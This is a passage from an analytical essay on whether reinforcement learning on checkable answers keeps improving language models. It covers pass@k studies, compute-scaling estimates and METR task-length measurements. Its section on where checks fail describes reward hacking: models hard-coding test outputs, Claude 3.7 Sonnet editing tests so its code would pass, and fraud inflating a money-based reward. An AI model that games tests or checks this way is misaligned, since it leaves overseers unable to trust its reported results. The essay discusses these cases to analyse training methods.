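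OpenAI had reported the same pattern earlier with fewer details. The figures below come from its announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and its paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The last column covers the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, where a gold medal required about 360 points out of 600.

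| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | Codeforces rating (percentile) | IOI 2024, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 808 (11th) | – |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 1,258 (62nd) | – |
| o1 | 74.4% | 1,673 (89th) | – |
| o1-ioi | – | 2,214 (98th) | 213 |
| o3, early versions | – | 2,724 (99.8th) | 395.64 |

The last two rows compare o1-ioi with o3. OpenAI built o1-ioi by giving o1 more RL on programming and adding a strategy that engineers had designed by hand. The system wrote 10,000 candidate solutions for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and ranked the groups to choose 50 submissions. It placed at the 49th percentile in the live contest. OpenAI later ran o3, which had been through much more RL, on the same problems. It passed the gold threshold without such a strategy, using only a rule that submitted the 50 attempts, out of 1,024, on which the model had thought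 longest.

o3 had also picked up a trick that good human programmers use. For a problem where it is hard to tell whether a fast solution is right, it would write a second program that was slow but simple, run both on small cases, and look for disagreements. OpenAI's engineers had built something similar into o1-ioi, and more RL made their version unnecessary. This is the kind of result that would persuade someone inside a lab that the method had a long way to run.

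Outsiders have less evidence, because OpenAI didn't publish the training questions or the algorithm, and each new model also spent more computation on its answers. OpenAI (2025) said in April that o3 had used ten times as much of both training computation and thinking, and was still improving. When o3 could run Python code, it scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, which left very little room to measure further improvement on that exam.

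Smaller projects had less success with RL. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several attempts to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One project had reported gains of 10 to 15% on maths tests, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Two others did better on the 2024 AIME, but most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 exam. Only DeepscaleR improved robustly across the tests. The starting model had already learned to imitate R1's answers, so perhaps the easy gains were gone. Still, these results are a good reason to distrust small improvements on a 15-question exam, though not a rise from 15.6% to 77.9%.

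Douglas therefore had good evidence in May 2025 for saying that competitive programming and maths had demonstrated the method. By late 2026, AI systems had moved far beyond contests and were solving famous open problems in mathematics and finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These results fit the first premise, but they don't show how much RL on checkable answers contributed, because a proof doesn't show how the system that found it learned mathematics.

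### Where the checks fail

All of this assumes that a score of 1 means success. Douglas's example of models that write a test's expected values straight into their code shows how that assumption can be wrong. Suppose a model has to write a function that squares a number, and the tests check only that 7 gives 49 and 12 gives 144. A program that only returns those two values would pass. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets the score without doing the task.

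The arithmetic of the training step makes the problem worse. If one of the two successes in the worked example had come from cheating, it would get the same +1.73 as the honest one, while training would make the six honest failures less likely. On a problem too hard for the model to solve, the cheat may be the only success in the group, and would then get +2.65. The algorithm strongly reinforces rare successes whether or not they are cheats, and the harder the problem, the more likely a rare success is to be a cheat.

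Reward hacking is much older than language models. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down. They also report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in early 2025, sometimes edited the tests so that its code would pass. Anthropic had noticed and partly corrected this before release. OpenAI also mentioned instances of reward hacking when it announced o1.

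According to Patel and AJ, Anthropic significantly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer rewards and closer monitoring. That is encouraging, but they also observe that engineers usually discover a loophole only after a model has used it, and that language models have far more possible actions than a robot arm. A drop in the hacks that developers know how to measure may be weak evidence of a drop in the others, and a more capable model can search for hacks more effectively.

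DeepSeek avoided much of the trouble by choosing its tasks carefully. It left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because they were hard to check. For contest problems whose official tests weren't public, it had another model write programs to generate tests, threw out any test that correct solutions failed, and kept those that caught known wrong solutions. This took a lot of work even though the problems already had right answers, and a claims department has no archive of known wrong solutions to test against.

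DeepSeek also used fixed rules rather than a model to mark the reasoning tasks, because it had seen such models become unreliable as markers during long training. In an example from its paper, DeepSeek trained a model using helpfulness ratings from a second model, and the ratings kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of RL.

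Even an accurate check improves only what it measures. R1-Zero mixed languages, but this didn't affect whether its answers were right, so nothing in training discouraged it. DeepSeek fixed this in R1 by adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language, and found in a smaller test model that the fix slightly reduced programming performance. Someone had to notice the fault, decide that it mattered, and find a way to measure it. For writing and other tasks it couldn't score reliably, DeepSeek relied on examples that people had helped to prepare, and used RL for only a few hundred steps.

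## Whether more training adds new abilities

R1-Zero scored much higher on the exam after RL. RL may have taught the model mathematics it didn't know, or it may have made the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If RL only makes models more reliable, the gains will stop once a model consistently does everything it could occasionally do before. The researchers' second premise, that more computing power extends the gains, would then fail.

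In May 2025, Patel asked Douglas and Bricken whether RL was producing new capabilities or "just putting the blinders on" the models. A month earlier, a group at Tsinghua University had reported that models without RL could match their RL-trained versions if they had enough attempts at each question.

### The Tsinghua study

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues in the Tsinghua group (2025), uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its score on a test is the average over all the problems. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of what the model can do at all, even if rarely.

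To estimate pass@k, researchers have a model attempt a problem n times and count the number of correct attempts, c. They then calculate the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, would include at least one correct attempt. This is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that other groups had trained. These were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. They compared each one with the model it started from on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves with six RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found only small differences between the algorithms. The table shows the model's results during their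 GRPO run, measured on 821 competition maths problems it hadn't trained on.

| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled the model's accuracy and barely lowered its pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. But on MATH500, an easier test, the model's pass@256 was still a point above its starting version's after 150 steps.

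Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once before RL and 19 after it, and all 19 were among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original had solved all but one of those.

A model with hundreds of attempts at a maths problem may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked the untrained model's reasoning by hand on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. The results looked much the same on programming tasks, where a correct program is almost impossible to guess.

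### How the better model falls behind

A model can gain a great deal of accuracy and still lose at 256 attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and the figures are invented:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Trained model, one attempt | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Original model, 256 attempts | 92% | 40% | 66% |
| Trained model, 256 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

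The trained model is 50 times as accurate as the original, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants one answer. But it no longer produces the approaches that occasionally worked on problem B, so more attempts at that problem don't help. The original model overtakes it after about 140 attempts.

At k = 256, pass@k gives a model full credit for a problem whether it solves it nearly every time or about once in fifty attempts. The metric therefore picks up rare successes but barely measures reliability, which is what most users are paying for. It also can't prove that a model is unable to solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

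### What Douglas and Bricken replied

Douglas thought the study had probably used far too little RL. He argued that the amount of computation in training is a decent proxy for how much new knowledge a model gains, and he doubted that these models' RL had used an amount comparable to pre-training. DeepMind's Go and chess programs had also used RL alone to learn things that no human knew. Douglas concluded that nothing in the algorithm prevents it from adding knowledge, given enough computation and a clean reward signal.

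Bricken agreed about the computation and added that narrowing a model's choices is valuable in itself. Monkeys with typewriters would eventually produce Shakespeare by chance, but he argued that real tasks allow so many possible actions that much of the difficulty is getting a model to concentrate on sensible ones.

The Go example shows that RL can create knowledge, but Yue and colleagues give a good reason why language models might not benefit in the same way. A Go program can start from scratch and explore, but a language model needs pre-training to get its first successes, and its later attempts are mostly ones that pre-training made likely. Attempts far from these are usually nonsense and score zero. Pre-training may therefore also keep the model close to what it can already do.

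Douglas was right that RL had used far less computation than pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that even R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much for RL as for pre-training. But pass@256 fell as the Tsinghua group trained for longer, so Douglas needs to explain why much more training would reverse the decline.

### Longer training and harder problems

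One possible reason is that training usually makes too few attempts at each problem. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. With the usual 16 attempts per problem, the model's maths performance stayed flat and then got worse, but with 512 it started improving again.

Their explanation is that an update rewards the correct tokens in the sample but can lower the probability of correct tokens that weren't sampled. Larger samples miss fewer correct tokens, and in a simplified simulation, very large samples eliminated these losses. A higher score doesn't prove that the model learned anything new, but it shows that an apparent limit of RL may only be a limit of one training setup.

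The strongest evidence of a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe*, by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They wanted puzzles that no model could have seen in pre-training, so they invented a programming language for an old Flash game about building robot-sorting factories and wrote new puzzles. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 at each of the 100 test puzzles.

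Ordinary pass-or-fail RL produced no improvement, because the training step gives the model no signal when every attempt fails. So Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for the share of test cases each program passed. This alone never produced more than a handful of complete solutions, but it gave the model some successes to learn from once pass-or-fail scoring resumed. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, then improved abruptly and eventually solved them all.

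This is hard to describe as making the model more reliable. It also required a verifier that could detect a partly correct program, and someone to notice that the model needed one. Douglas had said the signal must be clean, but for the hardest tasks it must also show when the model is getting closer to a solution.

### The evidence from 2026

Several papers in 2026 replicated the Tsinghua result. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Much of the early improvement was in formatting, but another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when formatting didn't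 count.

But *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts during training, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%. More training on the problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't raise pass@256, and it may make the model's answers to other problems less varied. In one of the paper's runs, 15 further passes through the training problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

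Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times in a row. During ordinary RL, the model began to solve some of them, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Some of these changes are probably luck, since a model that rarely solves a problem can miss it in all 256 attempts by chance. However, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above its starting level when they trained the model only on problems it was currently failing and penalized its wrong answers. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on the 30-problem 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems, while standard GRPO lowered it to 46.7%, a loss of two.

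RL has a larger effect when the model also gets a little outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary RL lowered the average pass@256 of five models by 0.5 points. They then added three rounds in which each model first studied a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, and the average rose by 9.8 points. The new ideas came from the stronger model, and RL reinforced them. This is encouraging for a company that has a better model or human experts to learn from, but it offers little evidence about how a lab would surpass both.

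The effect of RL also depends on how the starting model was trained. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL only sharpened a model that had already studied worked solutions to the same questions, but RL applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. A model that has already seen the solutions has less left to learn from RL, so some studies may have understated what RL can add.

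Office work also looks more like using tools and acting on the results than like sitting a maths exam, so *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the podcast case. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to search for facts and answer questions. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved five within 64 attempts that the original had not, and failed one that the original had solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. TheAI made the same gains on questions with two independent searches, and a split at least as uneven as the combined ten gained and two lost would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Training a copy to imitate correct searches on the same problems reduced the number of dependent questions it could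 solve within 64 attempts by four.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) is probably the broadest of these comparisons. RL still most often raised accuracy and lowered pass@1024, especially in maths. But on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, RL on maths problems raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contests, adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024.

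Cheng and colleagues also found that the model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question after RL, down from 3.24, although 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. They prove that RL could produce both gains and losses in pass@k by changing how often a model chooses each strategy, without adding new ones. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) similarly concludes that when the two models' pass@k curves cross, training has made some problems more likely to be solved and others less likely. It also concludes that the original model's ability doesn't set an absolute limit on what the trained model can do.

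The Tsinghua finding therefore seems accurate for ordinary RL on maths, but it doesn't establish a limit on RL in general. RL seems to add the most where the model rarely succeeds at first and the training gives it some way to start making progress. However, nearly all of this research used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and what happens in the largest models with the most RL is still known mostly to people inside the labs.

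The distinction may also matter less in practice than it appears. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time will finish the whole task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will finish 36% of the time. RL has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model can now do a task that was effectively impossible for it before. Bricken's defence of narrowing is therefore stronger for long tasks than for the maths problems in the Tsinghua study.

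### Why the labs started small

Patel wondered why the labs weren't already spending more on RL. He remembered Amodei writing that companies were putting only about $1 million into it, compared with hundreds of millions for the base model. Douglas compared the decision to a parable about space missions, in which a ship launched later with better engines may overtake one that left earlier. Similarly, a lab should find the right algorithm before it pays for a huge run. A failed pre-training run is also very expensive, whereas developers can add RL a little at a time.

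OpenAI quickly scaled up reinforcement learning, increasing the compute tenfold from o1 to o3, and Douglas said in May 2025 that everyone else was scaling up too. Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

These increases added little to the total cost of training because RL started out so small. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, ten times as much RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once a company spends equally on both, the next tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large, and the one after that makes it nearly ten times as large again. xAI seems to have reached equal spending with Grok 4 in July 2025, ten months after o1-preview. McGrew was right that there was an overhang, but it couldn't last long at that pace.

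### One score for a long episode

RL is also a slow way to get information into a model. A pass-or-fail score can carry at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and it carries less when the result is easy to predict. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in bits is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result carries, on average, exactly one bit of information when the model succeeds 50% of the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and to about 0.08 at 1%, because the model nearly always fails and another failure adds very little information. A success at the 1% rate is informative, but the developer has to run about 99 failed attempts to get one.

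Longer episodes take more compute, but the limit of one bit per episode stays the same. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the longest chains of reasoning yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Episodes that take a model hours could yield far less per token. In tests of how long a task models can complete, the evaluation organisation METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task. A training episode of that length with a pass-or-fail score would give the developer at most one bit.

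Pre-training provides some information at every token, but counting bits understates RL's relative value. Much of what a model learns by predicting web pages is trivia and phrasing, while a bit recording whether its program worked bears directly on what the developer wants. Developers can also get more information from each episode by scoring its parts. If a program faces ten tests, the number it passes can provide up to about 3.5 bits.

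The correctness scores from R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte, yet training on them raised its AIME score about fivefold. Most likely, the model already contained most of the mathematics, and training mainly changed which of its existing habits it used. This supports Yue and colleagues' reading of R1-Zero, and it is a reason to doubt that RL can teach a profession that pre-training barely covers.

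### Ord's millionfold estimate

In November 2025 Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, tried to work out from OpenAI's published charts what further RL would buy. The answer was that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need roughly a million times as much RL computation. The estimate has three steps:

1. OpenAI's o1 charts show accuracy on the AIME rising from about 20% to 80% when the model did 100 times as much computation while answering. The same increase in RL took it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL is half as steep, so RL needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain.
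2. Each new GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training computation as the last. Two older studies suggest that a model would need about 1,000 times as much computation while answering to match that improvement.
3. A thousand is three factors of ten. RL needs twice as many, which makes six, or a million.

Some evidence supports the slope in the first step. A later OpenAI chart shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL increased 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. Ord found that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same performance, which is what the slope predicts for ten times as much RL. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much extra RL it received.

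The second step is much weaker. The two studies date from 2021 and 2023, before reasoning models, and one was about board games. Small changes in the assumptions also have huge effects, because the errors are in the exponents. If a GPT-sized gain is worth 100 times as much computation while answering instead of 1,000, the answer falls from a million to 10,000. If RL also needs only 1.5 times as many factors of ten, it falls to 1,000. Ord calls the estimate an educated guess. It probably shows that RL scales poorly, but the million itself shouldn't be given much weight.

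Ord also argued that most of the benefit of the first reasoning models came from longer thinking. By his account, RL made Claude 3.7 Sonnet somewhat better at a given length of reasoning, but much more of its improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. A company pays for RL once but pays for the longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, which matters for the podcast case because an automated worker has to be cheap enough to employ.

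Ord expected 10 or 100 times as much RL to bring another jump or two in reasoning, after which gains would no longer be cheap. In 2026, AI systems solved famous problems, which is more than many people would have expected from a method near its limit. These results don't refute Ord's estimate, though, because the systems could also think for longer and labs may have found better algorithms.

### Scaling curves for RL

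Patel used Ord's estimate to argue against the people he had been interviewing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) accused AI optimists of using the prestige of pre-training's scaling laws to justify forecasts about RL. Over many tenfold increases in pre-training, a model's errors in predicting text had fallen along a smooth curve, which Patel called almost as predictable as a physical law. For RL with verifiable rewards, he wrote, there was "no well fit publicly known trend".

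This wasn't quite true. Two months earlier, Khatri and colleagues had published the results of more than 400,000 hours of computation on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that labs use for training. They found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

Here C is the RL computation so far, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the computation needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model correctly predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

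The curve makes RL more predictable but less promising, because the gains level off. If B is 1, a model has made 9% of its eventual gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M and 91% at ten times M. The next tenfold increase adds only another 8 points. A lab in the middle of the curve would see large gains and could easily mistake them for a lasting trend.

The best recipe in the study had a ceiling of about 61% on the kind of maths problem used in training, well below the maximum of 100%. Better methods can raise this ceiling. For example, storing certain numbers more precisely took it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model did better still. Liu and colleagues had similarly got past a plateau by having the model make more attempts at each problem. Improvements like these could fit McGrew's view that the remaining work is refinement.

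Patel was still right about the larger issue. Khatri and colleagues predicted scores on maths problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems, which is very different from predicting when a model will be able to run an accounts department.

Later work hasn't settled the question. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training and then continued training to step 350. A model trained only on maths kept gaining about the same amount each time its computation doubled, while another, trained on maths and code, levelled off as the S-curve predicted. The curves predicted results well for maths but less reliably for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also note that in April 2026 Meta reported steady gains in the training scores of its Muse Spark model, with no sign of levelling off. Over a short stretch, steady gains are nearly impossible to tell apart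 from part of an S-curve, so Meta's results can't show whether the gains will eventually level off.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) goes further and argues that no scaling law will hold for every RL environment. In RL the model generates its own data, so the data change as the model learns, whereas in pre-training they stay the same. A lab might find a reliable curve for each type of task, but it would then need a separate curve for every kind of office work.

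### "This decade or bust"

Developers can't keep increasing their computing power at the recent rate, which is the basis of an argument known as "this decade or bust". Training runs have grown quickly partly because companies have spent a rising share of their money on them and built ever larger data centres. Eventually they will reach limits on chips, electricity and what investors can afford, and growth will slow to roughly the rate at which chips improve and the economy expands. If scaling leads to AGI, it will therefore probably do so by around 2030. After that, computing power will multiply more slowly, and the chance of success in any one year will drop.

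RL reaches this limit sooner than its early growth suggested. Labs could increase it tenfold without adding computing capacity when it was a tiny share of the budget, but once it is half the budget, it can't grow much faster than total computing power. The table shows how long the millionfold increase in Ord's estimate would take, and how long the much smaller increase under the more favorable assumptions above would take.

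| Growth in total computing power each year | Time for a 1,000-fold increase | Time for a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 6 years |
| 4 times | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2 times | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.3 times | 26 years | 53 years |

Ord calculates that a millionfold increase on Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres as large as the one that trained it. The training run would use as much electricity as the world generates in five years. If the millionfold estimate is even roughly right, RL won't produce another GPT-sized jump through computing power alone. A thousandfold increase is conceivable, but only if rapid growth continues for several more years.

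The argument is most of a problem for McGrew, who expected existing ideas to be enough through 2035. If growth in computing power slows around 2030, progress from then until 2035 has to come from refining the methods. Douglas predicted an office worker by May 2030, just before the slowdown, so the argument is less of a problem for him, provided that the worker doesn't require anything like a GPT-sized jump from RL.

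"Bust" is too strong, because computing power would still grow after 2030 and researchers would still find better algorithms. AI systems might find them faster, which is why OpenAI plans to build an automated researcher. Patel thought it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn could discover the algorithm for AGI, though AI systems have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. He still expected AGI within a decade or two, but from models that learn on the job rather than from RL on ever more tasks.

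## From short problems to day-long tasks

The exam and contest problems that models learned to solve well through RL take a person minutes or hours, while office projects take days or weeks. The researchers' third premise is that developers can get models to do these projects by training them on longer and longer tasks.

The simplest reason for doubt is that errors compound. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish the task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. The table gives the longest task a model can finish at three overall success rates.

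| Success on each step | Steps at 50% overall | Steps at 80% overall | Steps at 99% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Each extra nine of reliability makes the tasks ten times as long, so small improvements can have very large effects. But an employer who needs a 99% success rate can assign tasks only about a seventieth as long as one who accepts 50%.

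The calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the task. A model that notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes moves down a row of the table, even if it makes just as many. In 2024, Schulman told Patel he expected better models to recover from errors after seeing only a few examples of how to get back on track, while weaker models just got stuck.

By May 2025, Douglas no longer considered the "nines of reliability" the main explanation. He told Patel that agents lacked context and struggled with complicated changes across many files.

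Bricken still thought the nines of reliability mattered, and that users could get more out of the models. He mentioned a long prompt for working out where a photograph was taken, which told the model to consider five hypotheses and give each a probability, though he admitted he hadn't tested how much the prompt helped. His other example supports Douglas's view better. In ClaudePlaysPokemon, a public experiment in which Claude played the video game, Bricken thought the main problem was how the model used its memory system.

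### Training when the score takes hours

Patel asked Schulman whether each move, from an hour to a week to a month, would need ten times as much computing power. Schulman thought longer tasks would need more intelligent models and more expensive training, but he didn't expect a clean scaling law. He suggested there might instead be "phase transitions", where a model reaches a certain level and can suddenly handle much longer tasks. He reasoned that people probably use the same mental processes to plan for next month and for ten years from now, and that language can describe either. A model that learned to plan in words might not have to learn each timescale separately. Schulman wasn't sure that "phase transition" was the right term.

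Douglas's example of a long task that is easy to score was "make money on the internet", which a developer could measure by checking a bank balance. But the developer would want to know where the money came from, since fraud would raise the balance just as honest trade would. A model might also work for weeks before earning its first dollar.

A month after the interview, Patel (2025) explained why he doubted Douglas and Bricken's forecasts about computer use. One of his main reasons was that an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the task correctly. This objection applies to any long task, and it adds to the problem that each score contains little information.

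R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each using the results of the one before. If the attempts in each step took two hours, the run would take about 2.4 years. More chips would let the lab make more attempts at once, but each step would still take two hours.

Labs can get around this problem in several ways. Agents usually work several times faster than people. A task that takes a person two hours might take an agent half an hour, which would shorten the run to about seven months. Developers can also use fewer, larger steps, start new attempts before the old ones finish, or score the work along the way. In a comment under Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that people learn on the job partly by judging for themselves how something went, and that developers could train AIs the same way. But he thought AIs at the time were worse than people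 at judging their own work, particularly once training gave them a reason to judge it generously.

Patel's objection is therefore a good argument that training on long tasks is expensive. It is easier to judge whether it is too expensive by looking at how much longer the tasks have become.

### How METR measures task length

The standard measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model spends on them. The 30-hour coding sessions that Anthropic promoted in 2025 therefore don't demonstrate a 30-hour time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, released after those sessions, had a 50% horizon of about five hours.

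METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on a collection of tasks from those fields. The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The model then tries each task six times, with roughly the same instructions and tools. Reviewers look for runs that cheated, and METR fits a curve to the results:

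chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours when b is 1 and 45 minutes when b is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how far an employer could rely on them.

METR chooses self-contained, well-specified tasks that a program can mark. This allows a fair comparison between people and models but leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. Few jobs consist of such tasks, and most involve other people. METR's contractors also start without knowing the project, so METR likens their speed to that of a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who has worked on the code for years. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic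 tests. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

METR's data also bear on the dispute between Douglas and Bricken. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six results would have matched on only about 3% of the tasks. GPT-5 could apparently do some of these tasks and not others, which looks more like missing context or skills than random slips. Bricken could reply that tasks that take people equally long may require very different numbers of steps from a model, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

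### Schrittwieser's full working day

In his essay "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", and on the MAD Podcast in October 2025, Schrittwieser projected that if METR's trend continued, agents would be able to work on their own for a full day in 2026.

Getting from GPT-5's horizon to eight hours takes 1.8 doublings. Since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every seven months, and at that rate it would reach eight hours in about September 2026. If it doubled every four months, as it seemed to be doing more recently, it would get there in March 2026.

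In February, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought this was much too conservative.

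The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model may not have reached eight hours. But later models have gone well past that mark, and Schrittwieser was right about the trend. A 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task still may not amount to working for a full day, since employers expect people to finish more than half of their assignments.

An exponential trend also doesn't show when it will end. METR found that an exponential fitted its early data much better than a straight line did, and has seen no sign of a slowdown. But the first part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and METR points out that small changes in such data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. Schrittwieser's method worked well for one year ahead, but like any other extrapolation, it would fail if growth stopped the following year.

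### The figures in late 2026

By 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the tests to measure reliably. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. METR (2026) reported that in January it had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and that the other lengths were estimates.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. It also reported that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

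The week-long figure needs a wide margin of error. METR (2026) estimated that, on the earlier set of tasks, the choice of tasks alone often created uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction, which would turn a 40-hour week into a range of 20 to 80 hours. Failures on very easy tasks also make the curve too shallow. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

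The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human timings. Different assumptions could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but they never moved the doubling time by more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, because METR's usual average includes only the people who succeeded. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might affect the doubling time. This was the only bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

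Equal doublings may not represent equal progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AIs and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So some of the early growth in METR's chart was easier than it looked, and the growth since then is more impressive.

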